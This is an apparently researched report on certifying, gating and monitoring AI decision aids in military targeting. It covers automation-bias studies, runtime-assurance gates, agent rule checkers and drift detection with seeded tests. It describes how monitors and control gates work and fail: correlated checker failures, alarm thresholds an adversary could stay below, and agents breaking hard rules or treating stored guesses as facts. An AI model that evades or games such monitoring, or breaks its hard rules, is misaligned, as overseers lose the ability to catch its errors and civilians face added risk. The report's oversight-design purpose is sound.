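In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with almost no background in AI switched their answers after 20% of AI recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

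Switching isn't necessarily automation bias, though, because half of the recommendations were right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested source. The study shows who is easily moved by advice, which is useful for choosing whom to train, but it doesn't establish that the people who switched most relied on the advice too much.

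Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect people who do this work in the military to differ from the public. The later study by Kahn and colleagues casts doubt on that. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the other group.

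The cadets were also harder to mislead. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, they switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The real difference may be larger, because the cadets were right more often initially and so had more correct answers to abandon.

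Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that military education reduces automation bias but not algorithm aversion. But the 45% may not measure how often people rejected help they needed, because the count appears to include cadets who were already right, received correct advice and had nothing to change. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets should have received AI advice in those rounds about 524 times, and the paper counts 516 trials. Advice that is randomly right or wrong on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer only about half the time, so a count limited to disagreements should be about half as large.

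The study has other limits, most of which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. These errors are the most dangerous kind for the site-review aid, because it gives a reassuring mark to any school it misses. The cadets answered the survey for a little course credit, and the public had answered three years earlier. The cadets' better results may come from training, selection or greater interest in the task.

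Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### Labels, explanations and time

The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The comparison group hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, since testing ought to affect how much people rely on a system. But in this experiment, the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets' response would have helped them only if the label had been true.

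A certificate is a label of this kind, so a careless one could do harm by making operators less watchful. Even an accurate certificate may do this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Analysts who use a very good site-review aid might therefore catch closer to 5% than 30% of its misses.

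Some systems show a confidence score for each recommendation. Before analysts see these scores, testers should check that marks scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time, including in haze and in cities. A score that is accurate only on average would encourage analysts to skip the sites where the aid is weakest.

Evidence on whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly is discouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from trials in which the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The result needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis and the participants were not military. Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results for attempts to improve reliance in general. Seven studies reported better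 reliance, five reported worse and six found no clear effect.

The aid would probably help the analyst more by showing her the dated image than by giving her a paragraph of reasons, because she can check the mark against the image herself. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently.

*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, summarises studies in which people relied on AI more when they had little time to look at the case before seeing its advice. They followed the advice less blindly when they had enough time after receiving it. A headquarters could apply both findings by showing the image for a minute before the mark appears, and by keeping the current item on the screen when the next one arrives.

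### Decisions with no right answer

All these measures require knowing which advice was right. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment for decisions where experts disagree, such as which of several wounded soldiers to treat first. DARPA (2022) explained that ordinary evaluation fails for these decisions because it needs agreed answers. The programme therefore measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a particular person. Its manager, Turek (2024), defines trust narrowly as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

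*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. Participants first answered questions that revealed their priorities, such as how much they favoured patients from their own unit or looked after their own safety. They then saw decisions from programs that matched those priorities to different degrees. When forced to choose between a matched program and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the matched program 85% of the time. They also gave higher trust ratings to programs that decided more as they did, but the correlation was about 0.22, so similarity explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

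The 85% figure measures which program people preferred, not whether they were wise to delegate to it. A medic who favours his own unit would presumably like a program that does the same, yet the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so a program matched to its user might get the least scrutiny where the user is already wrong.

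DARPA originally planned to include a human professional in a blinded comparison, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. The 85% comes from a choice between two programs, so it doesn't show that medics would rather delegate to software than to a colleague. This limitation matters because the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with no human supervising each decision, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors. A certifier could use the programme's alignment scores to check whether an adviser follows a commander's stated priorities. The legality of those priorities and the quality of the resulting decisions each need a separate review.

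### Testing the staff in an exercise

A headquarters could measure its analysts' reliance on the site-review aid by planting wrong marks during an exercise. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that military exercises already serve as testbeds for AI decision support. A small control team would mark some changed sites "confirmed", keep the answer key and make sure that no altered mark left the exercise network. It would record how analysts responded to both the planted marks and correct flags.

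Suppose the claim is that analysts accept at most 20% of wrong "confirmed" marks. In a test with 60 planted errors, they could accept no more than six if the result is to support that claim with 95% confidence. If three analysts see all 60, the result is good evidence about those three but weak evidence about their replacements. A claim about the whole unit requires testing more people, because any one person's errors tend to be alike.

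The control team also has to decide how often to plant errors. In the invented example, the aid misses 0.4 sites a day, so 60 errors would take 150 days to collect at the natural rate. Planting six a day shortens the test to ten days, but analysts who keep finding errors will look harder than they would in service. One compromise is to run most of the test at the faster rate, then have a few teams work for several weeks with very few errors and measure how much their catch rate drops.

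The same exercise can set a limit on tempo. Analysts might work at two, three, five and ten flags an hour, with planted errors at each speed. If their results stay steady at three but get much worse at five, the envelope's limit of three is justified. Testers should repeat the test at the fastest acceptable speed at the end of a night shift, because a limit based on rested analysts will be too high for tired ones.

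In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. ARI argues that without a few seconds the operator can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds might allow someone to stop an obvious mistake, but the volunteers in the aircraft experiments had 7 or 10 seconds to check just three features of a picture. For the site-review aid, five seconds per site would let one person approve all 353 "confirmed" marks in half an hour. A minimum time based on measured catch rates would be much more meaningful.

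Analysts should also record why they reject a recommendation. The reason should be specific enough for a supervisor to check the judgment and for developers to see what the aid missed, such as "Building has a new fence and a playground" rather than "Looks wrong." But if only rejections require a written reason, accepting becomes the easier choice, which encourages automation bias. The headquarters could also ask for a short reason on a random sample of acceptances. Software can record the rest, including which images the analyst opened, for how long and in what order.

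### Qualifying people and units

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that armed forces train operators in what a decision support system can and can't do. Those involved in lethal operations should also pass examinations for a qualification suited to their role. A written test could check whether an analyst knows that the invented aid can't see activity indoors, but not whether she would overrule a wrong mark at four in the morning. The examination should therefore include a practical part with planted errors and separate passing scores for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

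CSET also proposes certifying units in a continuous cycle and having them share performance data with analysts and testers. This addresses problems that examining analysts individually cannot detect. For example, three qualified analysts may each assume that someone else checks the "confirmed" marks, or they may lose unresolved flags when shifts change. As an invented example of the terms, a unit's certificate for the site-review aid might lapse after six months, or sooner if half of its analysts leave.

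Two other proposals concern responsibility. Under the first, each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, who would spread knowledge about the systems, document flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. This officer could face a conflict of interest, since reporting many incidents might make the unit look bad. Aviation safety officers have a similar problem, and armed forces reduce it by keeping safety reports separate from disciplinary action. Under the second proposal, commanders would set when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system.

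If an exercise takes three analysts away from a busy unit for ten days, the headquarters loses 240 hours of work, about as much as it takes to resolve 15 days of the aid's flags. A commander may reasonably ask for shorter tests, but certifiers should then claim less about the analysts in the certificate, for example by giving them no credit for catching wrong "confirmed" marks.

### Review at machine speed

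Critics argue that no training can make human review meaningful once software sets the pace. Strikes at the start of the war with Iran reportedly came every 86 seconds, and an article in War on the Rocks treats that interval as the time available for each decision. It concludes that Western armed forces can't use AI targeting at full speed and keep their present form of oversight. The article also describes a "triage trap", in which software may have narrowed the options before a commander sees any of them. Questioning the software's reasoning can use up the time it saved.

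Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, and many people can share the work. A large command could find 42 people if it considered it important. But armed forces buy these systems partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in 2003. If those 20 also had to review 1,000 targets, each would need almost 17 hours.

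Adding reviewers doesn't help when a target will move within minutes. For such cases, Boardman and McNeish describe how people can exercise control in advance by restricting where, when and against what a system may act. Automatic air defences such as Patriot already depend on such control. It works only as well as people foresee the situation when they set the restrictions, and in a crowded city they have a great deal to foresee.

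The War on the Rocks article proposes redesigning oversight so that AI helps with it. A second system could look for legal precedents, warn of political consequences or argue against every recommendation. That could speed up review, but the reviewers would then rely on two systems, which might miss the same problems. The headquarters would also have to measure how people respond to the second system's warnings, including how many correct ones they dismiss. People would still have to decide some questions themselves, such as whether to order a lawful strike that might wreck secret ceasefire talks. Planted errors can't test whether a commander weighs that risk correctly.

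The critics are right about any headquarters that speeds up without adding reviewers or time for review. Testers can measure whether a particular review is meaningful by planting errors at the intended tempo and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 5%, the approving authority should rate the risk almost as high as it would with no review.

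## Enforcing the limits during operations

A runtime gate blocks or reroutes an output that falls outside the envelope before anyone acts on it. Without one, someone could run the hypothetical site-review aid on a year-old image despite the certificate, and human reviewers might not notice. Aircraft designers have used similar mechanisms for decades, but a gate gives weaker guarantees when the output is advice.

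### Runtime assurance in aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Auto GCAS system detected that it was about to hit the ground, levelled its wings and pulled it up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple mechanism overrides a human or software controller whose commands would be dangerous.

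The best-known design is Simplex, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. The aircraft normally flies under a complex controller, which may contain neural networks or other parts that nobody can fully verify. A decision module monitors the aircraft and switches to a simpler fallback controller when it nears the edge of the safe region. Engineers certify the decision module and the fallback in advance. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws to keep the aircraft within that design's limits. ASTM International's standard F3269 sets out a recommended practice for aircraft.

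The switch has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Hobbs and colleagues compare switching too late to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

Runtime assurance appeals to certifiers because the safety proof covers only the small, simple parts, so developers can change the complex controller without repeating the proof. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback run correctly. The guarantee also fails if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the engineers' mathematical model.

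### What changes when the output is advice

An aircraft's monitor can measure height and speed, but a gate can't determine whether a "confirmed" mark is correct. If software could do that reliably, the headquarters would use it instead of the aid. The gate has to check related facts, such as the age of the image. Developers could therefore replace the aid's model without retesting the age check, but they would still need to test the new model's miss rate.

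The fallback also differs in that it is usually a person following a procedure. In the invented example, analysts working alone miss 20% of changed sites, while the aid misses 5%. Sending an entry to an analyst could therefore make a miss more likely, unless the analyst has information the aid lacked, such as a newer image or a local report. A Simplex fallback may fly less efficiently, but engineers have verified that it is safe. For a human procedure, the nearest equivalent to that verification is an exercise with planted errors.

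When engineers can't verify a fallback in advance, they can sometimes check it while it runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proves that this can keep a system safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. A headquarters could apply the same idea by requiring analysts, like the aid, to attach a dated image before they clear a site.

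Software can still provide the fallback for some tasks. *GURU* (2026) describes a design for engineering and operations in which learned agents make proposals and a rules engine controls when a validated solver takes over. A military planner could use this design for fuel calculations, but not for checking whether a building has become a school, because no validated solver can determine that.

The headquarters also has to decide what happens if the fallback can't finish in time. If a strike is due in 10 minutes and checking the site takes 20, the safe default is to leave the site off the strike list. But doing nothing can also be dangerous, because people may die if a gate withholds an incoming missile warning while an officer checks the warning.

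### From image dates to staff capacity

Gates can start with the inputs, using ordinary code to check an image's date against the 30-day limit before the aid receives the image. Leaving this check to a language-model agent would be unwise. *ContractBench* (2026) tested 38 model variants on 33 tasks in which they had to respect expiry times and preserve the exact content of data from tools. Larger and newer models did not consistently do better, and successive GPT versions scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%.

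The age check must also continue after the aid produces its mark. An image that is 29 days old on Monday passes, but by Wednesday it is 31 days old. A planner who opens the "confirmed" mark on Wednesday should see that it has lapsed. The gate can check origin by requiring a digital signature from a named supplier. The signature shows that nobody has altered the image since the supplier signed it, but the supplier may have recorded the wrong date.

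Other gates limit the system's role and tools. The aid has read-only access, so the database should reject any attempt to change a record. The strike-planning software can also reject a site if the aid's mark is the only evidence for it, because that use is outside the envelope. These controls work only within the connected software, so an officer could still read a mark off the screen and pass it on by telephone.

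Hard rules apply however confident the system is. For example, a gate can compare every proposed target with a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, and block any match. It should search an area around each listed position, because requiring an exact match would miss a hospital whose recorded coordinates were 100 metres off. The gate can't block an unlisted protected site, so passing this check doesn't show that a target is military.

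A confidence threshold sends uncertain cases to a person. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) treats a justified abstention or referral as an acceptable outcome, so a system doesn't have to guess to pass. But reviewing low-confidence cases can take a lot of staff time. Suppose the invented aid sends its 35 least certain "confirmed" marks to analysts each day, and these include half of its 0.4 daily misses. Analysts would make 175 checks for each changed site they found, compared with about six among the aid's ordinary flags. A threshold also does little against deception that leads the aid to give wrong answers with high confidence.

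Finally, a rate limit can hold back new recommendations once the queue is full, so that the system does not produce work faster than people can check it. Held items should stay visible, with the most dangerous first, or staff might take the lack of new recommendations to mean that nothing needs attention.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes explicit limits on an agent's time and resources, but stopping an agent in the middle of a step would require support from the model's provider. A headquarters that buys a commercial model should therefore test how quickly it can stop the agent.

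### Rules that check an agent's actions

An agent needs checks before each important step as well as on its final answer. Richard and colleagues describe constraint languages, in which testers write precise rules. A checker applies these rules just before the model's output becomes a tool call, so it can block a forbidden action before it happens. Researchers have tried such rules on deployed commercial products, but only in a narrow range of operating conditions.

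*AgentSpec* (2025) defines a rule as a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. If an agent replaced the site-review aid, the event could be an attempt to mark a site "confirmed". The checker would look in the log for an image of that site from the past 30 days. If it found none, it could stop the agent, ask a person to inspect the case or substitute another action, such as requesting an image.

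*AgentSpec* also allows the model to examine its own action as a response, but this is probably too weak for a certificate. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. If a site-review agent and its checker each missed 5% of changed sites and their failures overlapped as much, about 4.7% of changed sites would get past both. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no further significant difference, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a second supplier's model will fail independently.

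Rules can also cover what the agent's environment must provide. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the agent. In its example, a policy service must supply valid authorisation data, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. In Maven, one assumption would be that target intelligence is current, and someone would have to check it.

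Some designers formally verify a policy before deployment and then compare each proposed action with it, so the slow mathematical work is done before the operation begins. Richard and colleagues caution that a mission goal stated in ordinary language is too vague for formal proof. An engineer might prove that an agent can't change the target database without authorisation, but not that its plan fits the commander's intent.

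The rules are also software, so someone can change them. Sofia and colleagues list the logic that enforces rules of engagement among the things a software update can alter without new hardware. A small edit could turn a 30-day limit into a 300-day one. The headquarters should therefore keep a version history of its gates and, after every change, retest them with inputs they should block.

### Behavioural contracts with probabilities

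No one can guarantee that a language model will comply on every run, so *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) states the guarantee as a probability. Its contracts contain preconditions, recovery steps, limits on the agent's authority, and rules that must hold throughout a session. Breaking a hard rule even once breaches the contract, but the agent has a chance to recover after breaking a soft rule.

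To comply, the agent must have a probability of at least *p* of getting through a whole session without breaking a hard rule. It must also have at least the same probability of bringing the share of soft rules it satisfies back to 1 − δ within *k* steps whenever that share falls lower. With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3, the agent can break one soft rule and still comply. If it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to nine satisfied rules.

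The whole-session requirement is stricter than requiring a high average compliance rate. If errors are independent, a system with 99% compliance per step has only a 74% chance of completing a 30-step session without a violation.

Bhardwaj tested the method in 1,980 sessions with up to seven models, all on financial advice tasks. In the main experiment, each model completed 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without one. Another language model judged whether the agents followed 12 rules. On average, agents satisfied 97.3% of hard rules with a contract and 96.1% without one. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the seven models. Even with a contract, Mistral Large 3 broke hard rules about 4.2 times per six-turn session.

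The software logged these hard violations but did not correct them, so the experiment provides little evidence about blocking dangerous actions. It did ask the models to correct soft violations, and in longer sessions GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time, Llama 3.3 half the time and Mistral Large 3 17% of the time. A headquarters couldn't rely on such requests as its only fallback.

Bhardwaj's main claim is that contracts reveal hidden problems, because the monitor found about six soft violations per session with contracts and almost none without them. But he also reports replaying the sessions without contracts through the same evaluator. If the evaluator applied the same rules to both sets of sessions, it should have found the hidden violations in both, and the higher count with contracts would suggest that contracts made behaviour worse. If it applied different rules, the two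 counts aren't comparable.

The contract software added less than 10 milliseconds per action, but it relies on other software to determine values such as whether a response contains private data. A cloud provider's safety filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions, partly because the contracts contained words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter for the main experiments. Military documents probably contain even more words that trigger such filters, so testers should run all the filters and gates together.

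### When the gate creates a queue

Suppose cloud has prevented new photographs of 60 of the aid's 400 sites, and the latest images of those 60 are more than 30 days old. The envelope requires usable images of at least 380 sites, so a strict gate would stop the aid completely and analysts would have to check all 400 sites by hand. The certifying authority could instead approve a reduced mode for such days, with the aid reviewing only the 340 sites that have usable images.

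The 60 sites with old images go to analysts, and the aid flags about 40 of the other 340, so there are 100 checks to make. A fourth analyst helps for part of the day, which raises capacity from 72 checks to 80, so 20 are left over each day. After five such days, 100 checks are waiting, although some may concern the same sites. All these figures are invented.

The headquarters could slow the review. A quarter of the entries now need a human check, so 80 checks a day allow the aid to review 320 entries in that time. It would get through the list every 30 hours instead of every 24. The delay would matter little for buildings that rarely change use, as long as unchecked sites stay off the strike list. It could be a serious problem at the start of a campaign, when commanders want many targets at once.

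Adding one full-time analyst would raise capacity to 104. The workload would exceed that on about one day in five through ordinary variation, but the queue would clear on quieter days. The new analyst would have to be qualified, so this depends on having trained people in reserve.

The headquarters could also raise the age limit to 45 days. If this let half of the 60 old images through, the number of human checks would fall to about 73. But if a third of the changed sites among those 30 had changed after their image was taken, the aid's misses would rise from about 0.34 sites a day to 0.56. The extra misses would mostly be sites where no image analysis could have found the change.

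When a queue builds up in routine review, slowing down is probably the best immediate response. Loosening the limit changes the claim that testers examined, so the authority that signed the certificate should also sign for the change, after seeing how many extra misses to expect. Otherwise, a tired shift leader could loosen the limit in the settings to clear the queue.

### Who may override a gate

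Overrides are sometimes justified, for example when the date on an image is wrong or an analyst has a reliable report from that morning. Whoever decides on an override should know enough to judge the exception and, where possible, shouldn't be the person waiting for the target. The rules below are invented, but would suit the site-review aid.

| Reason for the block | Normal response | Who may make an exception | Limit on the exception |
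|---|---|---|---|
| Old or undated image | An analyst checks the site | The head of target intelligence, with other evidence | One site for 24 hours |
| Forbidden role or tool | The software blocks the action | Nobody during operations | The certifying authority must change the envelope |
| Match with a protected site | The software blocks the target | The office that keeps the list, after legal review | Until the next review of that site |
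| Low confidence | An analyst checks the site | A qualified analyst who has opened the image | One site for one day |
| Too many flags | Unchecked sites stay off the strike list | The certifying authority, by signing a new limit | A fixed date |

Each override should create a record of the blocked item, the rule that blocked it, the person who overrode it, the time, the evidence they saw and their reason. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes signed, versioned policies and signed receipts for decisions. An investigator could use these to establish which rule applied at the time and who overrode it. The signature wouldn't show that the reason was good, so someone outside the shift should review a sample of the reasons.

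The software should also prevent bulk overrides. If an officer can clear 500 entries with one click, the log will contain one reason for 500 different risks. Requiring a separate reason for each target would also slow down commanders who ignore warnings, as some reportedly did before the Minab strike.

Someone also has to decide when normal operation resumes. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay on the fallback until a specific condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return to the main controller as soon as the system is safe again. Unlatched switching suits a temporary problem such as cloud over a site. If staff suspect that an enemy has tampered with the images, switching should be latched, so that the aid stays off until its owner has investigated and signed an approval to resume.

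### Unwise plans and forced fallbacks

Like the rule checks used in testing, gates can't catch a plan that is permitted but unwise. Suppose software proposes sending the last reserve battalion to take a hill. The battalion has enough fuel, the route avoids protected sites and the attack is lawful. A gate would let the plan through, even if the commander will need that battalion elsewhere tomorrow. A rule that always keeps a battalion in reserve would block this plan, but it would also block the occasional attack that justifies using the last one.

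Checking items separately can also hide their combined effect. Six proposed strikes on bridges might each be lawful and sensible, but together they would cut a city off from its only hospital. A gate could count bridges, but only if someone had foreseen the problem. Staff need time to judge the whole plan, and a long row of passed checks may make them feel they have already done so.

An enemy can also exploit the gates. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex system for drones in which an attack can trigger the switch to a robust but less capable controller. Switching is right if the drone would otherwise crash, but it also lets an attacker choose when the drone performs less well.

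With the site-review aid, the attacker could try to overload the analysts. If the enemy disrupts the image supplier that covers half the list, the 200 sites without images go to analysts, along with about 23 flagged sites from the other half. Staff who can make 80 checks a day would end the day with 143 sites unchecked. If unchecked sites stay off the strike list, the enemy has protected its real military sites among them without moving anything. If the commander loosens the gate to clear the queue, civilians in sites that have changed face more risk.

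The headquarters can make this tactic less rewarding by arranging a second source of images, training extra analysts for emergencies and checking the most urgent sites first. It should also rehearse a day when most of the list falls back to manual review, and measure how many changed sites the analysts find.

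## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a certified system

A runtime gate can stop the hypothetical site-review aid from using an old image, but it can't detect that the aid has begun to miss more changed sites. The certification tests can't detect this either, because they took place before the aid was fielded. For this reason, Kapusta and colleagues treat assurance as valid only while the system stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks. They call for a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk, but leave each programme to set the intervals and thresholds.

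### Changes that version control misses

Drift can start in the world, the data, the model, an agent's memory or the operators' habits. Richard and colleagues found that testers usually repeat their tests when developers declare a new release. Version control, which records the software and settings in use, helps testers do this, but most drift happens without a release. The examples below are invented.

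| What changes | Example | Does version control record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Aid groups open clinics in disused barracks | No |
| The data | A supplier starts sharpening its images differently | No, unless the supplier announces it |
| The model | Developers retrain the aid, or an outside provider replaces a model it hosts | Yes for the retraining; often not for the hosted model |
| The agent's memory | An agent stores a guess and later treats it as a fact | No |
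| The operators' habits | Analysts dismiss flags more quickly than they did in the exercise | No |

Better records can reveal some changes to an agent, but not all. *KYA* (2026) describes software that computes a short code from an agent's whole definition, so that even a one-line edit to its instructions changes the code. According to the paper, the code stays the same when a new model runs behind the same prompt, a tool returns different data, or the documents the agent searches change. *KYA* therefore adds a check on how the agent runs in practice. This check could show, for example, that an agent configured for a mix of human and automatic decisions runs alone 90% of the time.

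Memory is the hardest of these to control. A navy could freeze the memory of the agent that maintains its shared map, but each new watch would then start with an outdated map, and the agent's purpose is to keep the map current.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires projects to monitor the operating environment and the AI's performance at an "appropriate rate". It doesn't define that rate, but a headquarters can work one out for the site-review aid. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert should also check its output.

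### Detecting a rise in missed sites

Suppose the aid's miss rate rises from 5% to 15%, so that it misses an average of 1.2 of the 8 changed sites each day instead of 0.4. All figures for the aid are invented. The average number of flags would fall only from 46.8 to 46.0 a day, while ordinary variation moves the daily count by about six in either direction. A supervisor who watched only the daily count would need more than a year to notice the fall reliably.

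The aid's own records can't show whether its answers are correct. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains that identical records can go with different facts outside the system, so a monitor that uses only the records must give the same result in both cases. For example, a "confirmed" mark with a high confidence score looks the same whether the building is a barracks or a school. So someone has to supply the true answer for at least some sites.

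The obvious way to monitor the miss rate is to check a random sample of the "confirmed" marks. Only about 0.1% of them are wrong, so an analyst who checks 20 a day, which takes almost seven hours, will find an error about every 44 days. If the miss rate triples, the analyst will find one about every 15 days. Even then, there is a 40% chance of finding no more than one error in a given month, which would not be unusual for a sound aid.

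Seeded tests are much more efficient. Each day, a small control team adds five sites that it knows have changed, without marking them for the aid or the analysts. This gives 100 tests in 20 days. If ten or more misses trigger an alarm, an aid that misses 5% of changes will set it off only about 3% of the time, while one that misses 15% will do so about 94% of the time. The alarm is less reliable for smaller rises and would detect an increase to 10% only about 55% of the time.

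With a 3% false-alarm rate for each 20-day period, an aid at its limit has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm over a year of separate periods. The chance is higher if staff recalculate the total every day, because they check it more often.

Twenty days is also a long time to wait after a serious failure. The headquarters could add an alarm that sounds at five misses in any block of 25 tests, which would take five days to run. If a faulty update raised the miss rate to 40%, the alarm would sound in 99% of blocks, compared with 0.7% for an aid at its miss-rate limit.

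The control team can also use the same seeds to monitor the analysts. A sound aid flags about 95 of the 100, and the team can count how many of those flags the analysts dismiss. If they dismissed 5% in the exercise and now dismiss 25%, the count will rise from about 5 to 24. However, seeding raises the share of flags that are correct from 16% to 24%, so analysts may take flags more seriously than they would without it.

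### Keeping seeds out of live lists

If the aid misses a seed, a civilian site ends up marked as a confirmed military one. The control team must make sure that this mark can't reach a strike list. It can give each seed an identification number that doesn't exist in the target database, so the planning software can't match it to anything. It can also withhold coordinates from the aid and have separate software add them afterwards, only to the genuine sites.

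A filter should remove the seeds before planners see the marks, and the software should then count the remaining entries. If 401 remain when there should be 400, the software should withhold the whole day's list until the control team finds the extra one. Analysts need to learn that a flagged site was a seed as soon as they record their decision, or someone may send a drone to look at it.

The team could avoid most of this danger by running the seeds through a duplicate of the aid on a separate network. But the duplicate may not receive the same supplier feeds or settings as the live aid, so the team could miss a fault in the live feeds or settings.

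Seeds can also differ from real cases. An archive from 2023 lacks both the changes that nobody noticed and this year's camouflage. The aid could flag every seed from that archive while missing more and more live sites. A better source is sites that analysts already know have become civilian. The control team can show the aid this week's image of such a site with its old military label, which tests the aid on current weather and data.

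These sites are scarce, however, and several may come from one satellite image. If the seeds came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 3% to about 12% under the beta-binomial model. The developers shouldn't have access to the seeds, because they might train the next version on them. The alarm thresholds should also be kept secret, because an enemy who learned them could try to stay just below them.

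### Behavioural monitoring and a frozen copy

An agent leaves more traces to monitor than a classifier does. Software can record which sources the agent reads, in what order and how often, then compare this week's pattern with the pattern at certification. Richard and colleagues describe a framework that measures the difference statistically. If a planning agent read the readiness report on 98% of runs at certification and now reads it on 80%, staff can investigate before the agent produces a bad plan.

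The comparison depends on a well-chosen baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers gave seven agents a large artificial drift. With a correctly calibrated threshold, the monitor raised its stronger warning for all seven. For one of them, an earlier, badly calibrated threshold had been more than twice as high and had produced only the weaker warning. Detecting a drift this large doesn't show that the method would detect a gradual one.

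Some monitors continually update their baseline. Richard and colleagues cite research in which these monitors detected sudden changes faster than fixed thresholds did. But they can miss a slow decline because the baseline shifts with it. For example, if an alarm sounds only when the miss rate is two percentage points higher than last month's, a miss rate that rises by 1.5 points a month will go from 5% to over 15% in seven months without triggering it. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing such monitors with a fixed reference.

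One reference for comparison is a frozen copy of the system as certified, with the same model, settings and starting memory. Staff regularly give it a sample of the live system's inputs and compare its outputs with the live system's. The site-review aid is a classifier that should mark the same image the same way every time, so even one difference means the live version has changed.

Even an unchanged agent will differ from its frozen copy on some tasks. Suppose earlier trials showed that two fresh copies agree on 90% of tasks. If the live agent hadn't changed, it would agree with the frozen copy on 80 or fewer of 100 tasks only about once in 500 comparisons. That result would be good evidence that the agent had changed, but not that the change was harmful, because the agent may have learned something useful. Experts can judge the 20 or so tasks on which the two differ, which takes much less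 time than judging all 100.

Comparing the live aid with the frozen copy can't reveal a change in the world, because both receive the same new images and make the same mistakes. Testing both on fresh seeds helps to locate the cause of errors. If the live aid misses too many seeds and the frozen copy misses the same ones, the problem probably lies in the images or the sites. If only the live aid misses them, staff should look for a change in the software. A headquarters that rents a model from an outside provider may be unable to make this comparison unless its contract obliges the provider to keep the certified version available.

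### What strikes reveal, and when

Strikes would be a poor test for the aid's errors, even if the loss of life didn't rule them out. With a miss rate of 15%, a force that attacked every "confirmed" site on one day's list and learned the truth about each would still have a 27% chance of finding no civilian site among them.

In practice, people discover targeting errors late, if at all. Assessors can confirm that a missile destroyed its target without checking whether the building was still military. An error is more likely to be discovered when a strike hits a school full of children than when it hits an empty warehouse, so the known errors aren't a representative sample. After the Minab strike, staff using the same databases went months without a published correction.

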